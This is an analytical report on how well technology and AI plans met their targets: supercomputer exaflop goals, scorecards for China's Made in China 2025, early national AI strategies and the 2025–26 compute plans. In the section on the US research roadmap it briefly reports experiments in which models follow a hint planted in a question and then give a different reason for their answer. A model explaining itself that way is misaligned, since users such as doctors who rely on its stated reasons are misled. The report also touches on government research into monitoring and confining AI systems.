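Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Neural networks work well with much less precise numbers, so AI developers moved to 16-bit formats, accurate to about three digits, and then to 8 and even 4 bits. Shorter numbers take less energy to move, and the circuits that multiply them are much smaller.

A computer's speed therefore depends on the length of the numbers it uses. In one test, half of a Frontier GPU did 34 trillion calculations a second with 64-bit numbers and 111 trillion with 16-bit ones. A genetics program that mixed long and short numbers ran at 6.7 exaflops on a machine whose official speed is 1.1 exaflops. On recent chips designed for AI, arithmetic in the shortest formats can be hundreds of times faster than 64-bit arithmetic.

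A government that promises "ten exaflops" without naming the number format could meet its target with a machine a small fraction of the size a climate scientist would expect. It also matters whether the figure is a measured speed or a theoretical peak, since Frontier's peak is well above the speed it reached on Linpack.

Kogge and Dally list machine learning and short number formats among the developments their group missed. This was a reasonable mistake in 2008, when the boom in neural networks was still several years away. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear weapons still need 64-bit arithmetic, so the exaflop goal kept much of its value for its intended users, but it became a poor measure of a country's capacity for AI.

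The TOP500 has become less informative for the same reason. Only 27 of the systems in its November 2026 edition were new, the lowest share in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

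Linpack is also a poor measure of how fast a supercomputer runs programs that constantly fetch data. LineShine reaches 1% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, a test built to resemble such programs.

The next thousandfold step would be a zettaflop (10^21 calculations per second). Kogge and Dally expect the energy of a 64-bit calculation to fall to 2 or 3 picojoules at best, so the arithmetic alone would take 2,000 to 3,000 MW. They consider it infeasible to reach a zettaflop on Linpack by 2036 and suggest aiming instead to make important programs 1,000 times faster, partly with chips specialized for each kind of work.

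## Made in China 2025 and its numerical targets

Made in China 2025, China's 2015 industrial plan, is much harder to score than a target such as building a supercomputer that reaches an exaflop on a standard test. It came with more than 250 targets for ten industries, and estimates of the share China met range from about a third to more than 86%.

### A short plan and a long roadmap

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Made in China 2025 on 8 May 2015. China was already the world's largest manufacturer, but the plan described Chinese industry as "large but not strong". It listed ten sectors for state support, including chips, robots, aircraft, ships, electric vehicles and medicines. Its goals were for China to join the leading manufacturing powers by 2025 and have a world-leading industrial system by 2049. One of its few figures was a target for China to supply 70% of its own core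 components and key basic materials by 2025.

Most of the figures are in a separate technical roadmap, known as the Green Book. An advisory committee led by a vice premier issued it that autumn, according to a translation by CSET (2020), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) reports that 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and representatives advised on its targets. Some targets were for China's share of the world market, some for the Chinese share of the domestic market or parts supply, and some for technologies to develop by a given year. By 2025, for example, Chinese firms were to sell 70% of the robots bought in China, and the rail industry was to make 40% of its sales abroad, up from a target of 30% for 2020.

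The Green Book also mixes targets with forecasts. Its chip chapter has no explicit market-share targets, only projections of the future size of the market and of China's industry. People scoring the roadmap have derived "targets" from these projections, such as supplying half of China's chips by 2020. The roadmap, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) put on its website, shows the world chip market growing to $537.5 billion by 2030. The market reached roughly that size in 2024.

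### Why the figures stayed out of the official text

The usual explanation for why the official documents avoided local-content targets is trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid subsidies that depend on using local goods instead of imports, so an official target could have become evidence in a trade dispute. The Wire China (2025), a business magazine, gives this explanation. In Bloomberg's *As Trump Weighs Tariffs, China’s Industrial Ambitions Loom Large* (2018), Jeremie Waterman of the US Chamber of Commerce called avoiding them "plausible deniability".

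The Chinese government says the Green Book's targets are unofficial and non-binding. Xinhua's *China says Made in China 2025 in line with WTO rules* (2018) quotes a vice-minister of commerce as saying that officials had checked the main plan against WTO rules and that foreign firms could take part. The roadmap was indeed not binding, but a vice premier was in charge of the committee, so local officials and banks had good reason to treat it as policy. Outsiders can't compare the roadmap with the full official plan, because the version that the State Council (2015) published is marked as abridged.

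### Five scorecards

Every major scorecard has a sponsor with some interest in the result. The count in *Made in China 2025* (2024) comes from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas of China's Manufacturing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Academy's strategy centre had helped to produce the Green Book, so the Academy was partly evaluating its own work.

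The other three sources are Western. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) of the research firm Rhodium Group wrote *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which lobbies for European companies there, published *Made in China 2025* (2025). Blaugher and colleagues work for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of trade with China.

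| Scorecard | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | Counted more than 260 goals | Over 86% met |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 Academy members and over 500 experts rated 16 industries on market position, technology and security of supply | 5 ahead of plan, 2 fully on plan, 8 "basically" on plan, 1 short |
| Boullenois and colleagues | Rated ten sectors on imports, reliance on foreign firms, competitiveness and technology | Strong on all four in rail and power equipment, less consistent elsewhere |
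| Blaugher and colleagues | Checked selected targets in each sector | Most key targets met in 5 of 10 sectors |
| European Union Chamber | Assessed self-sufficiency in ten sectors | Leader in 3, still reliant on foreign suppliers in 7 |

The Commission's report does not give an overall hit rate, but its tables contain enough information to calculate one. Of the 40 targets listed, Blaugher and colleagues mark 14 as met, 19 as missed, five as mixed and two as impossible to judge. The hit rate is therefore 35%, or 50% if mixed results count as hits and the two unclear targets are excluded. The choice of targets affects the rate considerably, since seven of the 40 concern aviation and China missed all seven.

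Much of the gap between 35% and 86% comes from how strictly the scorers treated dates. The newspaper counted China's space station as a goal achieved, while Blaugher and colleagues marked it as missed because China finished it in 2022 instead of 2020. The newspaper also gave credit for products that exist, even if few customers use them, and found that China had met most of its goals for operating systems and industrial software. The Academy's experts rated that industry the only failure, because foreign systems still dominate and China depends on foreign software for advanced design work.

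The Academy's result depends on whether "basically" on plan counts as success, much as the hit rates of Japan's surveys depended on whether "partly realized" did. Eight industries, including chips and aircraft, were "basically" on plan. The success rate is 15 of 16 (94%) if they count and seven of 16 (44%) if they don't. The experts also judged market success by an industry's rank in the world, so they weren't simply checking the 2015 figures.

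The scorecards differ even on simple facts. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, puts the Chinese share of China's robot market in 2024 at 48%. Blaugher and colleagues put it at 52%, and the Academy at nearly 60%. The 70% target was missed on any of these figures. The researcher Marina Zhang, quoted in *Made in China 2025*, an article from the Chinese business school CKGSB, estimates that China met 60 to 70% of the original targets. That is a reasonable middle view, though it is one expert's impression rather than a count.

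### Electric vehicles: four years early

The Green Book set a target for Chinese companies to sell three million electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, a year by 2025. Sales in China passed three million in 2021, including some foreign-brand cars such as Teslas built in Shanghai. Chinese brands alone had passed three million by 2022.

As with solar power, official planners badly underestimated the growth. Sales would have had to grow 25% a year to rise from 330,000 vehicles in 2015 to three million in 2025. They grew about 50% a year, reaching 12.9 million in 2024, according to the Academy. Even a 2017 government plan projected only seven million in 2025, according to JST, a Japanese science agency.

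The target was for Chinese brands to hold 80% of the home market, though Bloomberg, writing after the first revision of the Green Book, reported it as 90%. Their share was about 91% in 2024, above both figures.

Blaugher and colleagues attribute the success to support for buyers as well as manufacturers. Manufacturers got grants, cheap loans and discounted land. Buyers got tax exemptions, rebates and quicker registration, and cities bought electric buses and taxis. From 2015 to 2019, a car also needed a Chinese-made battery to qualify for subsidies, which gave Chinese battery makers a large protected market. Foreign carmakers did not have the lead in electric cars that they had in petrol engines.

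The planners deserve less credit for foresight. The Wire China points out that many of their targets for cars were for the fuel consumption of combustion engines, and that they didn't foresee electric cars overtaking combustion cars. The Green Book was right that the industry was worth backing, but a supplier that used it to decide how many engine parts to make in 2024 could have been left with much of its factory unused.

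### Chips: far behind on share

In 2020, China supplied 16.6% of its own chips, about a third of the 50% target that scorers derive from the Green Book for that year. Analysts expected the share to reach about 30% by the end of 2025. At that pace, it would reach 50% in about 2033, 13 years late.

This was a poor forecast as well as a missed target. Blaugher and colleagues quote two semiconductor analysts, Dan Kim and John VerWey, who found that the projections needed "highly questionable assumptions" and overstated how competitive China's industry already was. The industry's sales still grew about 16% a year, from 361 billion yuan in 2015 to 1.4 trillion in 2024. China's share of world capacity for older logic chips, with features of 28 nanometres or more, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

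The most advanced chips were a much harder target. A newcomer needs huge investments and years of experience, and the leaders keep improving while it catches up. China had learned to build high-speed trains by making foreign companies share their technology in return for access to its market. It couldn't easily do the same with chipmakers, because its electronics factories depended on foreign chips and would have suffered if the suppliers had stayed away.

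American export controls explain only part of the shortfall. The country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines began in October 2022, almost two years after the 2020 target date. Restrictions on particular firms, such as Huawei, started in 2019, but they can't account for a gap of 33 percentage points in 2020. The controls probably did more to slow China's progress on advanced chips after 2022.

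The pattern was similar for aircraft, although the controls were less sweeping. China planned to deliver its first 150-seat jet by 2020 but didn't do so until 2023. In 2024 the manufacturer COMAC delivered 13, which met about 7% of demand in China, against a target of 10% for 2025. The Chinese engine planned for the jet was still in trials. Only a few companies know how to make commercial jet engines, and they don't share the knowledge.

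### How the measure changes the verdict

| Measure | Electric vehicles | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 62% of world sales in 2024 | 11% of the industry's world value added in 2022 |
| Self-sufficiency | Most parts are local, but over 90% of computing and control chips are foreign | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Technical level | World leader in batteries | At least two years behind the leaders |
| Value for money | Most makers lose money | Over $150 billion of state-led investment by 2024 |

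Electric vehicles are a clear success on market share. They are less clearly a success on self-sufficiency, because carmakers still rely on foreign suppliers for the chips that run the car (The Diplomat, 2025), and they may not be a success at all on value for money. In its summary of *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, Rhodium Group rates the car sector, including petrol cars, as "mixed" on all four objectives.

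A badly chosen measure can make a success look like a failure, as it did with trains. China's state-owned train maker had half the world market in 2022, and Rhodium Group rates the sector as strong on every objective. But the Green Book set a target for exports to make up 40% of sales, and they reached only 16%, because China was building so many railways that domestic sales kept the export share low. Farm machinery has the opposite problem, because market share makes the sector look stronger than it is. Chinese firms have at least 90% of the home market, but foreign brands sell about 80% of the most advanced machines.

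Boullenois and colleagues explain that self-sufficiency in the Green Book can mean the share of goods made in China, the share that Chinese firms design and make, or the share of parts that are both local and under Chinese control. If a German company makes medical scanners in Shanghai with imported X-ray tubes, the scanners count as Chinese only by the first definition. The government has never settled which definition applies. In late 2024 the finance ministry drafted rules that would favour any product made in China, whoever owned the factory, and MERICS's *China Industries* (2025) reports that the State Council has since set a deadline for applying "Made in China" rules to government purchases.

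Nobody has a reliable figure for what the whole plan cost. China spent about 1.7% of its economic output on industrial policy in 2019, more than it spent on defence, but this covers much more than Made in China 2025. The strongest evidence against the plan as an investment is a 2024 study of individual firms, cited by Boullenois and colleagues, which found that the plan had steered subsidies into research without substantial gains in productivity or profit. The plan's defenders can reply that research takes years to produce such gains, and that a government worried about losing access to foreign chips may accept a poor financial return.

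### What the plan caused

Several targets were for things already happening. China built 5% of the world's ships by tonnage in 1999, 36% in 2015 and 53% in 2024. Chinese firms already had over 95% of the home market for wind turbines in 2015, so the 80% target for renewable energy equipment required no further gains from them. The electric car industry had received state support since 2007, and a 2012 plan had set a target of five million cumulative sales by 2020.

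The Green Book set only vague goals for drones, yet the Chinese company DJI now has almost 70% of the world market. DJI had state investment and subsidies, and was already the leader in 2015, so its success is weak evidence about industrial policy in general. But it shows that an industry could do extremely well without a numerical target.

The overall figures don't show an obvious effect either. China's share of world manufacturing rose from 14% in 2008 to 26% in 2015, but only to about 29% by 2023. By this measure China's rise slowed after the plan's launch, although the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) links the launch to a "notable acceleration in growth". The slowdown doesn't prove that the plan failed, because a larger share is harder to increase and the plan was meant more to improve what China made than to increase how much it made.

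State support increased after 2015. Investment through government guidance funds, which put public money into chosen industries, grew more than fivefold by 2020. But direct grants to listed companies rose at least as much outside the plan's ten sectors as inside them. The plan therefore probably redirected some of the money, especially through tax breaks and investment funds, but less than people often assume.

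Foreign restrictions made it harder for China to reach the highest technical level in chips, but they also gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose local suppliers. Chinese cotton-picking machines, for example, took over the home market after the United States restricted dealings with firms linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, where most of China's cotton grows. A count of goals met can't show how many China would have met without sanctions, so the high hit rate doesn't support the South China Morning Post's conclusion that sanctions were ineffective.

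It is also unclear how central self-sufficiency was to the original plan. Boullenois and colleagues think it was central from the start. According to The Wire China, it became a main goal only after relations with the West worsened. Mischer argues, most convincingly, that it was one aim among several in 2015 and became the overriding one after the American restrictions of 2018. If so, some of China's later progress towards self-sufficiency was a response to foreign governments.

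### Overcapacity and the foreign reaction

In 2018 Scott Kennedy, an American expert on China's economy, told Bloomberg that the chances of "massive waste" were "monumental". Local governments did fund many duplicate projects, because each wanted its own factories in the favoured industries. Electric car makers are now in a price war, and at least a fifth of China's industrial companies lose money. Buyers in China and abroad have gained from cheaper cars and solar panels, but Chinese taxpayers have paid part of the cost.

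The published targets also provoked other governments. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce translated the Green Book in late 2015 and shared it widely. The American trade investigation of 2018 referred 116 times to Made in China 2025, and the US government used its findings to justify tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. American officials also cited the plan when they tightened controls on foreign investment and chip technology. The US had other grievances, so some of this would have happened anyway. But China's explicit plans to replace foreign companies made it much easier to argue for these measures, just as Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped DARPA get its funding.

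Around April 2018, the Chinese government stopped talking about the plan and told the media to do the same, but it continued the policies under other names. This suggests that its leaders came to see the publicity, but not the plan itself, as a mistake.

Inside China, the targets were useful as a signal. Ministries and other central bodies issued 445 related policy documents by the end of 2018, local governments drew up their own versions, and major banks cite national plans such as the Green Book in their reports as guidance for lending. For foreign companies, the Green Book was a good guide to where they would face subsidized competition, but a much worse guide to when they would face it. A European carmaker that took the home-market target for electric vehicles seriously in 2015 would have had several years to prepare for losing customers in China. Some foreign observers dismissed the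 plan because it offered them no investment opportunities. Artificial intelligence was not among the ten sectors, and China gave it a separate plan in 2017.

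## The first national AI strategies, 2016 to 2024

China's 2017 AI plan included a target for the size of the industry in 2030, and by the government's own figures the industry passed it in 2025. Other planners underestimated AI too. American researchers who published a roadmap in 2019 expected some language abilities to arrive about ten years later than they did. The national plans of China, the United States, the European Union and Britain didn't make large general-purpose models a priority until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

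### China's industry targets

China's cabinet issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows three stages, in which China was to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had targets for the "core" AI industry and for the related industries it would stimulate.

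| Stage | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

In March 2026 China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the country's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and above the target for 2030. The plan implied growth of about 22% a year between 2020 and 2025, but if the industry only just met its 2020 target, it grew by about 52% a year.

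These figures come from the ministry that promotes the industry. The figure of 1.2 trillion yuan first appeared in December 2025 as a projection by a research institute under the ministry (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, the figure presented at a national industry conference was over 1 trillion yuan (Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025*, 2025). In January 2026 the ministry gave 1.2 trillion yuan again, which Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) described as an estimate.

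Estimates of the industry's size also depend on which companies count as "core". Published estimates for 2020 ranged from about 150 billion yuan, which barely met the target, to more than 300 billion, which was double the target. But the 2025 figure is so far above its target that China very probably met it even if the ministry counted generously. The target for related industries is almost impossible to check, because any company that uses AI could qualify.

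In December 2017, the industry ministry also published a three-year action plan (available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*) with more concrete measures for the first stage. One target was 96% accuracy in recognizing Mandarin speech by 2020. Several Chinese companies were already advertising 97% in 2016, so the target was either out of date or based on a harder test not named in the plan.

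The planners were good at identifying China's weaknesses, which they said included original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, the shortage of these chips became one of the main limits on Chinese AI companies.

China's planners were less good at choosing companies. In late 2017 the science ministry picked four to lead in particular uses of AI: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. But DeepSeek, which a hedge fund founded in 2023, did more than any other company to convince foreigners that China's AI had reached a world-leading level in 2025.

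### China's promised rules and safety assessments

The 2017 plan set target dates for AI safety measures. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security (the Chinese word also means safety). By 2030 the system of laws, regulations and norms was to be more complete.

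Part of the first stage came late. A government committee published principles for AI in 2019, but more detailed ethical norms did not appear until 2021. Binding rules soon followed for recommendation algorithms (2022), faked images and voices (2023), and generative AI (2023). The generative AI rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Hundreds of services had completed this process by 2025.

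China therefore kept most of its 2025 promise, which was easier because it had promised only an "initial" system. It still had no general AI law, although the cabinet had put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024. The assessments were also narrower than the plan's wording suggests. The 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, most of them kinds of banned, discriminatory or otherwise harmful content. It helps testers find out whether a chatbot will produce forbidden political statements, but it is much less useful for finding out whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

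### The American community roadmap of 2019

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) contains the most detailed forecasts of the period. Gil was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Selman was about to succeed her. They organized three workshops in the winter of 2018–19, and 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organizations took part. The researchers set milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, leading to "stretch goals" for 2040.

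The milestones are partly targets and partly forecasts, because the researchers expected them to be met if the government paid for the work. Counting from publication, the first set was due in 2024, and the others are due in 2029 and 2034. Many are too vague to score. For example, AI systems were to "combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms" within ten years, but someone could have claimed in 2019 that they already did. The six below are clearer.

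| Milestone | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: change topics, return to earlier conversations and keep track of what people want | 2034 | About ten years early |
| Language: read a textbook, do the exercises and write new teaching materials | 2034 | About ten years early |
| Reasoning: understand a long series of events with many characters, such as a film | 2034 | Early, though models still miss visual details |
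| Explanation: give specific, understandable reasons for actions and recommendations | 2024 | Late: the explanations are clear but often unreliable |
| Learning: notice and correct for changes in data within a narrow field | 2024 | Partly met |
| Robotics: learn from non-experts' demonstrations in everyday settings | 2024 | Late |

In 2019 voice assistants could answer a question or play a song but usually lost track after a few exchanges. The researchers expected assistants to hold an extended conversation on one topic by 2024, a personalized one by 2029 and one that moved freely between topics by 2034. ChatGPT could change topics within a conversation in 2022, and by 2025 chatbots could draw on what a user had told them months before. The first dialogue milestone therefore came about two years early and the last about ten years early.

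The textbook milestone was met in a similar way. By 2024, models could take in a whole textbook at once, solve many of its problems and write new lessons for a particular student. The film milestone is harder to judge, because the researchers wanted AI to understand the plot "through analogy and abduction" (reasoning to the best explanation). Google showed a model answering detailed questions about a 44-minute silent film in early 2024, but it is hard to tell what kind of reasoning the model used.

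A system can appear to meet a milestone, such as explaining its recommendations, without doing so. Any chatbot will give fluent reasons for a recommendation, but in experiments since 2023, researchers have slipped a hint into a question and found that models often follow the hint and then give a different reason for the answer. A doctor who relied on such an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis could be badly misled.

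The researchers wanted AI to keep learning as the world changed. For example, a hospital's diagnostic program should detect when a new scanner produces different images, and correct for the difference. Software can often detect such a change, but engineers usually have to retrain the program. Language models partly avoid this problem by looking up recent information, but most of what they learned in training stays fixed until the developer releases a new version.

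Robots can now learn to fold clothes or pack boxes from demonstrations. But trained operators usually give these demonstrations, often hundreds of them, and the milestone was for ordinary people to teach a robot in everyday surroundings. The next robotics milestone, safe handling of objects around people in homes and elder care, isn't due until 2029.

One set of milestones, on how machines should represent what they learn, got the order of events wrong. The researchers thought robotics would probably make progress first, followed by conversation after ten years and the textbook after fifteen. Language came first instead, and robotics is still behind. A university that used this order in 2019 to decide which laboratory to expand would have wrongly chosen robotics over language.

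### Did the roadmap foresee large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Doing this well requires it to learn grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning, and people can use the same model to translate, write programs or answer questions.

Gil and Selman's researchers thought the knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, and they wanted a public network of facts that machines could process directly, like Google's private one, which held 70 billion statements about a billion things. In their view, software would first have to convert encyclopedias and other documents into such facts. This approach was a more automated version of the one used by the 1980s programmes, which relied on hand-written rules. Language models instead learned directly from the documents.

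The researchers also expected engineers to build AI from separate components, such as ones for language, planning and memory. Within five years, developers were supposed to be able to choose the abilities a system needed and assemble it from ready-made parts. This wasn't entirely wrong, since developers now connect language models to search engines and other tools, but most of the abilities are in a single model.

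The roadmap discusses attention, which lets a neural network pick out the parts of its input that matter most and is central to today's language models. But the example it gives is traffic forecasting. Google had published an early language model built on attention in October 2018, just before the workshops. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019, six months before the roadmap came out. GPT-3, which made the range of uses for language models much clearer, appeared only in 2020.

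The roadmap's boldest forecast is that AI in 20 years would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". More than a decade of that period remains, but the forecast already looks wrong by the roadmap's own standard. To illustrate how versatile people are, Gil and Selman quote a list of human abilities that includes reasoning, using language, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarizing information, making art and writing histories. A single general-purpose model can now do nearly all of these, some at an expert level.

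### Money for universities

Gil and Selman asked for national research centres, each funded at about $100 million a year for at least ten years. Each would support roughly 100 professors, 200 engineers and 500 students. To strengthen the case, they cited other countries' spending, such as Germany's €3 billion and France's €1.5 billion, much as DARPA had once cited Japan's plans.

In 2020 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, began setting up AI institutes with about $20 million each over five years. That is about $4 million a year, or 4% of the yearly funding the roadmap proposed for each centre. The foundation had invited applications only two months after the roadmap came out, so it had probably planned the institutes before then.

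The dates, like those in the American fusion plan of 1976, depended on public money, most of which never came. But the language milestones were still reached early, because companies paid for the work. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, about as much as one of the proposed centres would have spent in a year.

### The American research plan and its revisions

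The US government published its first national AI research plan in October 2016. The plan set priorities for public funding, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to address, according to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a summary from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Its long-term topics included research on general-purpose AI, which industry turned out to be very willing to fund.

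The plan gave loss of control more attention than most later plans did. It called for research on monitoring and confining AI systems that could rewrite their own software, and on making AI act in line with human values. GCRI, an American institute that studies catastrophic risks, quoted the plan's statement that this "remains an open research area" and agreed that it was important (GCRI, 2022).

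A companion policy report from the White House was more relaxed, accepting the view that general AI was at least decades away. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a research institute concerned with superintelligent AI, quotes its conclusion that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The White House reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, because work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the skills to deal with bigger ones later.

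That argument is reasonable for training researchers, who can apply what they know about small failures to larger ones. It works less well for policies that make sense only if very capable systems might be dangerous. In October 2023, for example, a presidential order required companies to tell the government about training runs above a certain size. An official who expected only ordinary software faults would have had little reason to require these reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

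The government has revised the research plan twice. Before the first revision, AAAI's leaders called the plan "a significant document" (AAAI (2018)). The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* followed an executive order requiring agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, and it added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* came out about six months after ChatGPT. It discussed generative AI but kept the eight strategies and added one on international cooperation.

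### Europe and Britain

The EU's December 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence set targets for governments and companies together to invest at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. Official estimates put investment in 2020 alone at roughly €13 to 16 billion. The EU probably met the first target if it was a three-year total, but not if it was a yearly rate. In 2024 the EU's auditors criticized the targets as vague and noted that nobody had updated them since 2018.

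The EU's investment target also didn't distinguish between kinds of spending. A bank's chatbot and a supercomputer for training new models could both count, so the EU could have met the target without gaining the ability to train a leading model. The gap between EU and American investment more than doubled from 2018 to 2020.

The EU revised its plan and proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft law sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or policing. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for such models during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

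Britain published its National AI Strategy in September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3. Unlike most early plans, it directly mentioned loss of control, and it committed the government to taking seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose goals don't match people's. It also promised a review of the country's computing power, which came out in March 2023. The next month the government announced a £100 million taskforce on large models, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. The sentence about long-term risk may have made this quick response easier, but the public reaction to ChatGPT was probably a much bigger cause.

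| Plan | Compute before ChatGPT | Loss of control before ChatGPT | First major response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | Chips listed as a weakness | General call for "controllable" AI | Rules for generative AI, about 8 months |
| United States, 2016 and 2019 | Research on better hardware | A research topic | New edition of the plan, about 6 months |
| EU, 2018 and 2021 | Shared supercomputers | Ethics guidelines and human oversight | Supercomputer access for AI start-ups, about 14 months |
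| Britain, 2021 | Review promised | Named as a long-term risk | Taskforce on large models, about 5 months |

All four governments knew that AI needed computing power, but they mostly treated it as one of many useful resources, alongside data and skilled workers, rather than as something that could largely determine which country had the best AI.

### Why the planners missed large models

The planners thought of AI as a collection of separate abilities or uses, each with its own research and pace. The Chinese plan has headings such as swarm intelligence, "cross-medium" intelligence and autonomous systems. The EU's draft law was organized by use, and Gil and Selman's roadmap has separate timetables for dialogue, memory, causal reasoning and emotions. Then one kind of model improved many of these abilities together, so several milestones were reached early, at about the same time. Anyone who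 had treated the milestones as independent would have thought this extremely unlikely.

The Chinese planners partly anticipated language models. They wanted breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, much as language models do, and models with "natural language understanding at the core". But these were two items in a long list, and the plan gave no reason to fund them more than the rest.

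Planners also made little use of the best trend available. In May 2018, before the EU's plan and the American roadmap, OpenAI published figures showing that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Planners couldn't tell from these figures what the extra computing would achieve, and researchers didn't publish good measurements of how language models improve with size until 2020. Planners therefore had a better excuse for neglecting the trend in 2016 and 2017 than when they revised the plans in 2021.

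A common defence of these plans, which has considerable merit, is that they were meant to build skills and institutions, not to forecast. The American research plan was a guide for funding agencies, and a student who trained in machine learning because of it had useful skills whichever method succeeded. Gil and Selman were also more accurate about institutions than about milestones. They warned that universities lacked the data, computers and engineers to compete with company laboratories, and that professors would keep leaving for industry. Both problems got worse. In January 2024 the US government began a pilot programme to give academic researchers access to computing power.

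The defence is weaker when an agency has to choose what to fund. If it can afford a public network of facts or a large computer, but not both, it has to judge which will matter more in ten years, and that judgement is a forecast even if nobody gives it a date. Gil and Selman's roadmap would have been a good guide to the shortage of engineers, but it would have pushed the agency towards the network of facts.

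## National AI and compute plans of 2025 and 2026

The first national AI strategies treated computing power as one resource among many. By 2025 it was at the centre of governments' AI plans, and most of their new targets are for inputs that money can buy, such as chips and electrical power.

| Promise | Due | Type of target | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: public AI computing up from 21 to 420 AI exaflops | 2030 | Input | Over £1 billion committed | One machine added, £750 million set aside for the next |
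| UK: new national supercomputer in Edinburgh | 2027 | Input | Up to £750 million committed | Funded again after a cancellation |
| UK: AI Growth Zones of 500 MW each, one above 1 GW | 2030 | Input | Mostly private | Five zones named, power supply uncertain |
| US: permanent computing service for researchers | No date | Input | Yearly budgets and partners | Moving out of its pilot phase |
| US: double the productivity of science and engineering | About 2035 | Outcome | Yearly budgets | No agreed way to measure it |
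| China: over 70% uptake of AI devices and agents, then over 90% | 2027, 2030 | Outcome | No sum in the plan | Not yet due |
| EU: call for bids to build five AI "gigafactories" | End of 2025 | Input | €20 billion fund announced | Missed the date |

Most of these promises aren't due yet, so it is too early to calculate what share were kept. But we can already check whether the money exists, whether the figures make sense and how fast the rest of the world is advancing.

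### Britain's plan for 420 AI exaflops

In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. More than half of this is for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, smaller companies and public bodies free use of AI supercomputers. The AIRR had 21 AI exaflops in 2025, nearly all of it from Isambard-AI in Bristol and the rest from Dawn in Cambridge. The department aims to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030.

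AI exaflops are measured using lower-precision numbers than the 64-bit ones Linpack uses. Isambard-AI reaches about 0.2 exaflops on Linpack, so its 21 AI exaflops aren't comparable with Frontier's 1.1 exaflops.

The government chose a fairly demanding baseline. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament, in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence: Research*, that in July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn was open only to a few early users, on about 400 chips. Counting from that month would have made the promised increase look many times larger.

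The budget is enough only if computing gets much cheaper. The first stage of the AIRR cost about £250 million, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, an article for a research-policy news service. That is £12 million per AI exaflop. A budget of £1 billion for another 399 AI exaflops allows £2.5 million for each, so the price has to fall by almost a factor of five. Over five years, that requires about 37% more computing per pound each year, which is roughly the rate at which AI chips have improved recently. The department could also close part of the gap by measuring performance at even lower numerical precision, at which newer chips run faster.

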